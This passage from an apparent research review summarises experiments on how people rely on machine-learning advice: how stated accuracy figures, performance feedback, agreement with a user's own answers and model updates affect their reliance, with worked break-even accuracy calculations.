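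### False claims about a model that detects fake reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, made both true and false claims about their model, whereas Yin and colleagues made only true ones. Their participants, again on Mechanical Turk, decided whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the deceptive ones for an earlier study. The model, a simple classifier that gave each word a weight, was right on 87% of 320 test reviews.

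Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews. The prediction appeared together with the review, so participants gave no answer before seeing it, and a switch fraction can't be calculated. Some participants also saw an explanation. One kind was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights, using the darkest colour for the largest weight. It didn't show which answer each word favoured. The other kind was a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive.

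| What participants saw with the review | Share of reviews they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Stating the model's accuracy alongside its prediction raised people's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone, but they would have done better by copying the model every time. Explanations without a prediction helped only slightly, and the similar reviews did not help significantly. The small gain from highlighting words may have come from the practice reviews. One participant noticed that a deceptive practice review had many highlighted uses of "my" and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

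When people could see the prediction, the heatmap helped much more, but mostly by making them agree with the model. They agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have judged about 71% of reviews correctly, only a little below their actual 72.5%. A heatmap that shaded random words also increased agreement, to 73.4%. People agreed with the model more often when they saw the real heatmap, which suggests that they found something meaningful in it, but there is little sign that it helped them catch the model's mistakes. Lai and Tan compared agreement with right and wrong predictions in five conditions. People agreed more with the right ones in all five, but the difference was significant only for the accuracy statement and the random heatmap.

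Agreeing with the model more often improved people's accuracy here because the model was far more accurate than its users, who were close to guessing. The break-even formula implies that such users would also gain from a much weaker model, as long as they didn't accept wrong advice more often than right advice. However, Lai and Tan tested only the model with 87% accuracy.

For the false claims, Lai and Tan kept the model's predictions the same but told people the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. As the stated accuracy fell, people agreed with the model slightly less, and their own accuracy mostly fell too. Half of the reviews in the dataset were genuine, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Even so, people who were told the model was 50% accurate agreed with it more, and were right significantly more often, than people who were given no figure.

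Following a model no better than a coin flip would barely have lowered these participants' accuracy, because they did little better than chance themselves. But that doesn't explain why they trusted the model more than people who had seen no accuracy figure. Lai and Tan point to earlier research in which ordinary people, and even doctors, had trouble interpreting numbers and acting on them. Participants may also have taken any figure as a sign that someone had tested the model, and therefore as a recommendation, without thinking about what 50% means. The random heatmap also raised agreement without adding useful information, which fits this explanation, but Lai and Tan did not test the explanation directly.

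The effect disappeared for participants whose 50% statement added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement with the model was about 10% lower than with the percentage alone, and their accuracy about 7% lower. The count apparently made it easier to see how poor such a model would be, but neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly from the results for participants told nothing about the model's accuracy. Because the 50% figure was false, understanding it better made participants' answers less accurate.

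### Explaining what 75% means

Comparing a model's accuracy to something familiar might help people who have trouble with percentages. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people on Prolific, another online marketplace for research participants. For each of ten loan applications, participants decided whether to approve it, saw the model's recommendation, and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, some also read that the model was 75% accurate, and the rest read the figure with an analogy. In the analogy, the model was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, the five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

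Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer. Final accuracy was 54% with no figure and 55% with the figure, but significantly lower, at 48%, with an analogy. People who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the system at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 among those who barely knew it, but they did not rely on the model more appropriately. In written comments, 57 of the 102 people who saw an analogy were negative about it, and 14 of them said the percentage had been clear enough.

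He and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding the model's accuracy was not why people failed to use it. They think it more likely that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans, and that the analogies made the risk of relying on the model more vivid. Yin and colleagues' finding that people followed the model more after seeing both scores supports the idea that people overestimated their ability. But He and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought their own judgments were, so the explanation remains a guess. It also covers only some of the errors, since about half came from agreeing with the model when it was wrong.

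A follow-up with 248 people found no difference in reliance between the three analogies, even though participants knew far less about French trains than about weather forecasts. Everyone in that study saw all three analogies and no one worked without one, so it couldn't test whether analogies lower accuracy. The choice of 75% as the model's accuracy may also have limited what He and colleagues could find. In the first speed-dating experiment, a stated accuracy of 70% had no detectable effect before the feedback either, and explaining a figure that people don't act on may have little effect. Analogies for a model with 95% accuracy might work differently.

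The loan experiment also allows a rough test of the break-even formula. The model was right in seven of the ten cases. In a pilot, 20 people judged the loans without it and were right 43% of the time. In the main experiment, people switched to the model's answer in about 39% of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the model was right, and in about 59% of the cases where their first answer was right and the model was wrong. For someone who is right 43% of the time, accepting wrong advice one and a half times as often as right advice raises the break-even accuracy to about 53%, if errors are independent. The model, at 70%, should therefore have helped, and it apparently did, since people who saw its recommendations without an accuracy figure were right 54% of the time. These numbers are approximate, because the pilot was small and each participant in the main experiment saw just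 three wrong recommendations.

### Does any figure raise trust?

Later research also found that people follow a model more when its stated accuracy is higher. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that people in a speed-dating task agreed with the model more, switched to its prediction more and reported more trust in it when its stated accuracy was higher. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews research in which stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than confidence scores did.

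The effect of giving people a middling accuracy figure instead of none is less clear. Yin and colleagues detected no difference at 60% or 70%, nor did He and colleagues at 75%, but Lai and Tan found that even 50% raised agreement with the model. Kim and Song found the opposite in experiments from 2020 and 2023, summarised in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). People trusted an AI less, and were less likely to accept its recommendations, after reading that it was 80% accurate or had a 20% error rate than after reading nothing about its performance.

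Different expectations could explain some of this disagreement. A stated accuracy should raise trust if it is higher than people expected and reduce trust if it is lower. Lai and Tan's participants may have expected little from a program that judged hotel reviews in 2019, and people who now use capable AI systems every day may expect more. But expectations can't easily explain why "50%" raised trust, since few people would assume that a model does worse than chance.

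Vicente and Matute's first experiment compared telling people how often an AI is wrong with telling them how often it is correct. They asked 175 students to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI's recommendation appeared with each of the first 60 images. The AI was wrong on ten of these, all samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others were given no figure.

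The students who had read no figure followed the wrong recommendations more as the task went on. In the second half of the assisted images, they made significantly more errors on the 40/60 samples than those who had read "20% wrong". The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.997 for the comparison between the two wordings). These results give weak support to Vicente and Matute's recommendation to emphasise the risk of error over accuracy.

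The students' main results cover only samples that the AI got wrong, so they show that an accuracy figure can reduce over-reliance but not whether it improves accuracy overall. The task was also easy for people to do alone. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without the AI, even though they had been given a general warning about errors. An AI that is right on more than 80% of cases can evidently still increase errors if its users would have noticed its mistakes on their own.

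On a harder task, an AI with a similar stated accuracy helped. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answer, 49.8% after, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. If the AI was as accurate on these cases as in the past, they gained about a third of what they would have gained by always copying its answer. The test statistics imply that there were about 27 participants. All of them read the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't separate the figure's effect from that of the AI's answers.

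Telling people a model's true accuracy may help most when the model is poor and they assume it is good. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell lies from the truth with help from AI advisers of different quality. People who didn't know that their adviser was poor detected the truth less often than they could have alone, but their accuracy recovered once they learned how good it was. A good adviser improved their accuracy whether or not they knew its quality. The researchers found that people relied too much on the poor adviser partly because of what they expected AI could do.

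## Experiments in which people infer accuracy from results or from agreement

Many people who use a model never see an accuracy figure, or have little reason to believe the one they see, so they must judge the model from experience. If they learn the right answers afterwards, they can count the model's mistakes. Otherwise, almost their only evidence is how often the model agrees with them.

### Trust when people see every result

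*Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly people learn from results. In a simulated factory inspection, 30 people, mostly students, checked drinking glasses they couldn't see. A warning light came on when an automatic monitor judged a glass to be faulty, and the participant chose to pass the glass or examine it. The screen then showed the glass's true condition. After every glass, participants estimated the monitor's accuracy and their own, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each person used seven monitors in random order, checking 30 glasses with each. The monitors' accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

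After one glass, trust in the seven monitors did not differ significantly. After five, the monitors ranked in the same order by average trust as by accuracy, and average trust stopped changing by about the 25th glass. Trust rose in monitors that were more than 70% accurate and fell in less accurate ones, so Yu and colleagues describe 70% as a threshold.

This matches the break-even figure from automation research, but it is a threshold for trust, not decision quality. Participants had no information except the light, so if good and faulty glasses were equally common, someone without it would have been right half the time, and any monitor above 50% would have helped. That includes the 60% monitor, which people trusted less the longer they used it. Even the 30% monitor was useful, because anyone who always did the opposite would have been right 70% of the time. Few people seem to have done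 this. Even when participants estimated a monitor's accuracy at 10% or less, they followed it for 45% of the last five glasses.

Participants also overruled good monitors. The line that Yu and colleagues fitted to their data implies that someone who believes a monitor is 70% accurate follows it about 85% of the time. If that belief is correct, each override is more likely to be wrong than right, and the person is right about 64% of the time, compared with 70% if they always followed the monitor.

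People's expectations may affect this threshold, and also their response to a stated accuracy. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which 22 people used only monitors with accuracies of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, starting with the perfect one. Trust in the 80% monitor rose slightly, while trust in the 70% monitor fell steadily to about a third of the way up the scale. Participants in the later experiment also began with a perfect monitor, which they used for ten practice glasses. People who start with a poor system, or with low expectations of machines, might begin to trust a model at a lower accuracy.

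### How misleading a short run can be

In the 2019 experiment, Yu and colleagues spread the errors evenly, so the monitor that was 80% accurate made exactly two errors in every ten glasses. Outside the laboratory, errors can cluster. If each prediction independently has an 80% chance of being right, then over a short run the model will quite often look less accurate than it is.

| Cases seen | Chance that an 80% model scores 70% or less |
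|---|---|
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 1% |

Comparing two models is also hard. Over 20 cases each, a model with 70% accuracy has a 29% chance of scoring at least as well as one with 80% accuracy, and a model with 60% accuracy has an 11% chance.

Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment had formed different levels of trust after only five glasses. Over five cases, a model with 80% accuracy has a 26% chance of making two or more mistakes, and one with 60% accuracy has a 34% chance of making at most one. Some users of the more accurate model will therefore, by chance, get a worse first impression than some users of the less accurate one.

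*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites Nourani and colleagues (2020) and Chacon and colleagues (2022) as evidence that an algorithm's early mistakes can make people sceptical and lead them to under-rely on it later. The problem is probably worse when people can choose whether to consult the model, because those who stop consulting it also stop seeing evidence that might change their minds.

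### Comparing the model's accuracy with one's own

People deciding whether to rely on a model need to know how accurate they are without it, even if they know exactly how accurate the model is. Yu and colleagues' participants estimated the accuracy of the three most accurate monitors well but significantly overestimated their own accuracy when working with those monitors.

*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people use an algorithm only where it is more accurate than they are. In most of the experiments, students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, with help from an algorithm. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images, and the researchers told the students this. Without help, students were typically right about 95% of the time on easy images and 52% on hard ones. Unless they could tell the algorithm's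 right advice from its wrong advice, they should have ignored it on the easy images and followed it on the hard ones.

In one experiment with easy and hard images, 162 students could request an algorithm's answer by waiting one second. Students who had practised on both kinds of image requested it for 40% of the hard images, compared with 30% among those who had practised only on easy ones. Both groups requested it for 8% of the easy images. On hard images, students were right 67% of the time with the algorithm's answer and 59% without it. On easy images, they were right 83% of the time with it and 95% without it. The difference on easy images may exaggerate the harm from seeing the algorithm's answer, because students probably requested it for the images they found unclear.

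The students would have been right about 70% of the time if they had followed the algorithm on every hard image, but they scored only 61%. Liang and colleagues tried to close this gap in a further experiment with 65 students. After each block, all the students saw the algorithm's score and their own. Half had also read beforehand that using the algorithm on every hard image would give them 70%. These students requested the algorithm's answer on 56% of hard images and scored 65%, while the others requested it on 47% and scored 63%. Neither difference was significant. In both experiments, students usually accepted the answers they requested on hard images, so they lost accuracy mainly by not asking. The researchers suggest that some students wanted to practise and improve at the task themselves.

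Feedback doesn't always make people use a better aid more. In the experiment with 162 students, showing them their own scores after each block had no overall effect on requests. Among those who had practised only on easy images, it lowered requests from 24% to 15% of all images. These students may have used the scores to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Liang and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people had a simple rule for identifying honours students that was right 70% of the time. People who received feedback departed from the rule more often.

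People did much better in an image-recognition task where they learned the right answer every time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 online workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and oven. Each worker had one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The classifier's output appeared beside the image, with darker green for the categories it scored as more likely. The researchers switched it off for a quarter of the images to measure how well people did alone.

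All three classifiers raised people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers compared people's assisted accuracy with an upper bound, calculated by counting an image as correct if either the unaided person or the classifier got it right. To reach the bound, someone would have to accept all right advice and reject all wrong advice. Assisted accuracy came close to the bound with every classifier, so people must have been good at telling right advice from wrong.

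Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think the feedback helped people learn what the classifier could do. But everyone received feedback and saw the classifier's confidence, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that rating their own confidence may have made participants think harder. The task may matter most. Someone who can't make out a blurred shape may recognise a boat once the classifier suggests it, and can often see that a suggestion of "oven" is wrong. Someone predicting whether a speed-dater wants a second date can't check a suggestion in this way.

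### How little agreement reveals

Feedback on a model's performance is often unavailable in time. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions, where it takes years to learn how an admitted student does, and nobody ever learns how a rejected applicant would have done. They suspected that people without such feedback treat a model's agreement with their own answers as a sign that the model is accurate.

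Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. In a yes/no task, a person and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, with a as the model's accuracy and h as the person's, the share of cases in which they agree is:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + a(2h − 1)

The second form shows how much agreement depends on the model's accuracy. If the person is right 63% of the time, 2h − 1 is 0.26, so raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points raises agreement by only 2.6 points. If the person is right 50% of the time, raising the model's accuracy doesn't change agreement.

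| Unaided accuracy | Agreement with a 60% model | Agreement with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 49% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 63% | 53% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 74% |
| 95% | 59% | 86% |

The people who most need an accurate model are therefore the least able to recognise one by how often it agrees with them. If someone does worse than chance, as people did when they judged loans unaided in He and colleagues' pilot, a more accurate model would agree with them less often than a less accurate one.

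The person who is right 63% of the time would need about 20 cases with outcome feedback to tell whether a model's accuracy is 60% or 90%, with a 5% risk of error either way. If they saw only whether the model agreed with them, they would need more than 400 cases, even if they knew their own accuracy exactly.

This calculation assumes independent errors. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the person, the two will agree more often without the model being any more accurate. When a person and a model are each right 70% of the time, they might agree on between 40% of cases, if they never make the same mistake, and 100%, if they make all the same mistakes.

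### Three experiments on agreement

Lu and Yin used this range in their first experiment. The task was again to predict speed-dating outcomes in two steps. They first ran a pilot study with 315 people to find cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer. They chose 20 of these cases for the first part of the experiment. The majority in the pilot had been right on 14 of them and wrong on six.

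Lu and Yin then built three sets of predictions, each right on 14 of the 20 cases. One set matched the majority's answer on every case, one on 70% of cases and one on 40%. To lower agreement without changing accuracy, they reversed predictions in pairs, one on a case where the majority was right and one on a case where it was wrong. The 301 participants received no feedback. In the second part, all participants saw the same predictions on ten cases that people tend to be unsure about.

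In the second part, the group whose model had agreed with them most followed it significantly more than the group whose model had agreed with them least. The difference was about half a standard deviation in the switch fraction and a third of one in the agreement fraction. Participants also thought their model was more accurate when it had agreed with them more, although all three models were equally accurate. They relied more on both its correct and its incorrect predictions.

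People were thus drawn to the model that could help them least. The model that always matched the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could correct none of them. The model that matched the majority in only 40% of cases was right on all six, but it was wrong on six others where the majority was right, so accepting all its advice would have brought no gain. At the acceptance rates pooled in *Beyond AI advice* (34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice), however, it would have raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

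In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants saw the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases before starting the second part, but never learned which predictions had been wrong. The accuracy shown was 50% for some participants and 80% for others, and the model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of cases. This time, participants followed the more accurate model more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall.

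Among people who learned that the model had scored 80%, those it had agreed with less often followed it slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt themselves. Participants saw only the model's score, whereas those in the experiments of Yin and colleagues also saw their own. But Lu and Yin's participants could have roughly estimated their own score from how often the model agreed with them. If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone on half the cases, that person was right on 30% to 70% of all cases. If it agrees on 80% of cases, the range is 60% to 100%.

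The third experiment, with 402 people, tested whether agreement matters more when people feel sure of their answers. The model agreed with most people on some cases and disagreed on others, and Lu and Yin varied how confident people tended to be about each kind. When people felt sure about the cases where the model agreed with them, they followed it less afterwards if they also felt sure about the cases where it disagreed. Confidence about the cases of disagreement made no significant difference when people felt unsure about the cases of agreement. There was a similar pattern in participants' estimates of how much more accurate the model was than they were.

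These results are less certain than those of the first two experiments. The four groups worked on different cases in the first part, and although Lu and Yin had intended them to agree with the model equally often, they did not. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin dropped everyone who had agreed with the model on more than eight of the 12 cases, which left 308 people.

Judging a model by whether it agrees with one's confident answers makes sense if those answers are usually right. The table shows that agreement with someone who is right 95% of the time is quite informative. But Lu and Yin easily found cases on which most people were confident and wrong, and on those cases people who judge this way will favour a model that makes the same mistakes they do.

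### Agreement that raises confidence but not reliance

A later experiment found much weaker effects on reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 online workers to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. They used two models that were both 66% accurate overall but disagreed on some cases. On ten hard cases in the first half, they chose between the two models' predictions so that the one shown matched the participant's own answer on nine, five or one of the ten, depending on the group. Some participants learned the true outcome after each case. In the second half, everyone used the same model without feedback.

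Among people who had received no feedback, those the model had agreed with on five hard cases were 0.38 points more confident in their own predictive ability, on a five-point scale, than those it had agreed with on only one. Agreement on nine cases may have raised confidence by another 0.17 points, but the evidence for this further increase was weak. Among people who had received feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

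How often the model agreed with people had no clear effect on how much they relied on it. Without feedback, the switch fraction (how often people changed their answer to the model's when the two differed) was about nine percentage points higher after five agreements than after one, but this difference was not significant at the usual level, and nine agreements did not raise it further. Feedback more clearly reduced how much people followed the model.

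The extra confidence had no basis, because the researchers had chosen the predictions to match or contradict each participant's answer regardless of whether that answer was right. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases.

The choice of cases may explain why Fogliato and colleagues found less effect on reliance than Lu and Yin. They varied agreement on cases where people tend to be unsure, whereas Lu and Yin's first experiment used cases where people felt confident. People who doubt their own answer have little reason to trust a model more when it gives the same one. Participants in the rearrest experiment also saw the model's estimated probability, so they could judge the model by more than agreement.

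### Why a short session may not predict later use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people's behaviour was sometimes still changing when the experiments ended. In Liang and colleagues' last experiment, for example, students asked for help on hard images more often over successive blocks. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change how they use an algorithm over time.

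A single average can hide several effects. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone first gets the algorithm's help. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it on earlier cases. Together they make up the global effect, which compares people who have always had the algorithm with people who never have. The immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs. For example, an algorithm that helps at first may do harm later if people stop checking its advice. An algorithm may also confuse people at first but help once they learn its weaknesses.

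The break-even formula shows how this could happen. Suppose someone who is right 63% of the time gets a model that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. At first they accept 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, which raises their accuracy to about 65.5%. After months of use, they accept 90% of both, and their accuracy falls to about 60.3%. The immediate effect is a gain of 2.5 points, the habituation effect is a loss of 5.2 points, and the global effect is a loss of 2.7 points. The model is still right 60% of the time, but the accuracy it needs to break even has risen from 50% to 63%. The 90% acceptance rates are invented, and people might equally become more selective with practice.

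Using an algorithm may also change how well people work without it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. When an experiment switches the model on and off for the same person, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' did, the unaided cases come from people who have recently used the model. These people may do better or worse than people who have never seen it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an experiment that can measure all four effects. It randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to gain it or lose it at different times. Comparing people who have just gained the algorithm with people who have never had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing people who have always had it with people who have just gained it gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost it with people who have never had it gives the skilling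 effect. This design needs more participants than a simple comparison of people with and without the algorithm, because fewer of them contribute to each estimate as the experiment goes on.

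## Experiments that change the model's error rate and score the final decisions

Finding the break-even accuracy directly requires an unaided baseline and several models, at least one of which is too weak to help. Few experiments have both. Many leave out the baseline, use only models that are better than people, or measure something other than accuracy.

### Detecting lies with a weak or a strong model

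In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to each read ten short accounts of personal experiences, such as an operation or a car accident, and judge whether each was true or a lie. Half were lies. Each account came with a prediction from an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants knew which. The AI was fictitious. The researchers invented its predictions to match the chosen accuracy, so stated and observed accuracy changed together.

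The prediction appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants answered on an identical slider. Loconte and colleagues could therefore calculate an AUC (0.5 is chance) for both the AI and the people it advised.

| Model accuracy | AUC of the model alone | AUC of people with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

People who used the strong model did much worse than the model alone. People who used the weak model did slightly better than that model alone, but the difference was not significant.

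Everyone in this experiment worked with a model, so the results can't show whether the weak model helped. Meta-analyses that Loconte and colleagues cite put ordinary people's unaided accuracy at about chance, and in one earlier experiment untrained judges of interview transcripts were right 54.7% of the time. The weak model helped if these participants would have scored an AUC of 0.50 alone, but did harm if they would have scored 0.60. The strong model almost certainly helped, since 0.76 is far above what lay people usually manage. Even a comparison with an unaided group might not have shown whether the weak model helped. The break-even formula predicts almost no change when a model and its users are about equally accurate, and the confidence interval around the 0.57 extends three points on each side.

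Participants departed most from the AI's scores when it classified an account as a lie. Their answers were then on average 19 points closer to the "true" end of the slider than the AI's, compared with only 5 points closer to the "lie" end when it classified an account as true. The AI's scores averaged about 25 points from the middle, so participants' answers averaged about −5, barely on the "lie" side, after a "lie" classification and about 19 after a "true" one. For both classifications, participants departed further from the weak model's scores than from the strong model's.

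Loconte and colleagues also found that people's answers were further from the AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. They had expected the opposite for the strong model. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. Someone who ignored the AI and placed the slider at random would land on average about 25 points from an AI score of 5 and about 45 points from a more confident score of 45, so a growing distance is weak evidence that people distrust confident predictions. For predictions of "true", the distance in either direction did not grow with confidence, which suggests that people gave the confident ones more weight. It did grow for predictions of a lie, so people may really be reluctant to accept those when the AI is confident.

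The word "incorrectly" in the title fits rejections of the strong model's accusations better than rejections of the weak model's. The researchers gave wrong predictions the same range of confidence as right ones, so an accusation from the weak model was right about half the time at any confidence level. Rejecting an accusation from the strong model was usually a mistake, but no more often at high confidence than at low.

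Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike the social consequences of making a false accusation. Overconfidence may also play a part, since people who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies tended to move further from its answers. Even those with the 89% model rated themselves slightly above it on average, at 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (they are better). Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the instructions didn't mention any consequences for the people they accused.

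Two earlier experiments, summarised by Loconte and colleagues, also found that people gain little from lie-detection models. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) used a model that was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule the model or adjust its judgments within limits, the accuracy of the final decisions fell to chance. If these people would also have been at chance without the model, it gave them no benefit, even though it was much more accurate than they were. The formula can produce this result if people reject nearly all the advice, or if they accept wrong advice much more readily than correct advice.

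Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) gave one group no algorithm, showed a second group its predictions, and let a third group choose whether to see them. People without the algorithm were less willing to accuse anyone. Those who chose to see a prediction followed the algorithm's accusations more often than those who were shown one automatically. Loconte and colleagues showed the prediction to everyone, so they may have found more resistance than they would have among people who chose to see it.

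### What people will pay for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) let people watch a tool make mistakes, whereas the people who distrusted the weak lie detector had read how weak it was. The tool was a generative AI that drew diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched it attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group, and everyone then saw a summary of the results.

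Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram from their instructions. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. With this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| Observed error rate | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
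|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, and both steps down were significant. But the bids fell by only six cents, while the value in the last column falls by twenty. Some caution is reasonable because ten attempts are a small sample. Even so, someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would estimate 83%, 67% and 50% after watching, and should bid about 42, 33 and 25 cents. That is a fall of about 17 cents, still much larger than the one Anthis and colleagues observed.

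People undervalued the best tool the most. They may have doubted their ability to write the instructions, or wanted some payment for the effort. Either would lower bids in every group, but neither obviously explains why the error rate affected bids so little.

People in this experiment bid for the tool instead of choosing between its answer and their own, so the experiment has no unaided accuracy, assisted accuracy or break-even. It is only indirectly relevant to the formula. If people's willingness to use a model changes little as its error rate changes, they will follow a weak model almost as much as a good one, and most of the difference in their results will come from the model's errors.

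### When a more accurate model makes people do worse

Two models with the same error rate can differ in how easily people can predict their errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the 2025 experiment with the same main title), a 2019 paper from Gagan Bansal's group, studied this with an online game. Workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They couldn't tell by looking, because the researchers had generated the right answers at random. For each object, a worker could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. Workers saw the result each time.

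In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object that matched a rule, such as small circles, and on no others. The group calls the line between a model's successes and failures its error boundary. One worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and after a few more mistakes realised that colour didn't matter.

The break-even accuracy in this game depends on what the worker knows about Marvin's errors. Someone who accepts every recommendation breaks even when Marvin is right 80% of the time, because one mistake cancels four successes. The penalty for errors can therefore also move the break-even accuracy far from 70%. Someone who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong makes a profit at any accuracy above zero.

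Workers earned more when the rule had one part than when it had two, and generally earned less when objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that matched the rule, workers took longer to learn it, but most eventually did. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects that didn't match the rule, only about half of the workers made the best choice, and they barely improved with practice. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam. This may have removed genuine participants who failed to learn, making learning look easier than it was.

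Predictions about people probably resemble the hardest version of the game. No simple rule separates the speed-daters a model misjudges from those it judges correctly, and part of the outcome is unpredictable. Users are therefore unlikely to learn which predictions to reject, and will likely accept right and wrong advice at more similar rates. The model's break-even accuracy should then be closer to the users' own accuracy.

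When developers update a model, users who have learned its weaknesses can lose that advantage. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with the same game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group the error boundary stayed the same, for another the new errors were a subset of the old ones, and for a third Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before.

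Workers in the third group earned less than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, while those whose update introduced no new errors earned more. Under the study's payoffs, new errors can reduce earnings by much more than the higher accuracy can raise them. Before the update, someone who knows the rule accepts 80% of the recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. After it, they can earn at most 3.4 cents, a gain of 0.2 cents. But if every new error falls on an object where they have learned to trust Marvin, and they keep accepting the same recommendations, they earn only 0.2 cents, a loss of 3 cents per object until they relearn the boundary.

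The game exaggerates the loss because its penalty is four times as large as its reward. The loss was also at least partly temporary, since earnings stabilised again after the disruption. But a more accurate model can also lead to worse decisions when only accuracy counts. Suppose someone who is right 63% of the time has a model that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and has learned to accept 90% of its right advice and only 30% of its wrong advice. Their assisted accuracy is about 81%. An update raises the model's accuracy to 75% but makes its errors unfamiliar, so they now accept 90% of all its advice. Their assisted accuracy falls to about 74%, which is still better than they would do alone. The model accuracy at which they break even rises from 36% to 63%.

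Kong and colleagues cite Bansal's research as evidence that a more capable AI can hurt a team. In that research, the harm comes from people acting on outdated knowledge of the model, so an update can hurt the team however accurate the model is. Kong and colleagues' own theory involves a different cause, double-counting, which can do harm only if the AI is less accurate than the person.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining creates new errors. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. With logistic regression, the AUC for reoffending rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but the new classifier was wrong on 28% of the cases the old one had got right. For hospital deaths, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A classifier's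 AUC can rise while its accuracy falls. If the old classifier was right on at least half of the hospital cases, the new one was right on at most 70%. So not all of these updates clearly made the classifier more accurate.

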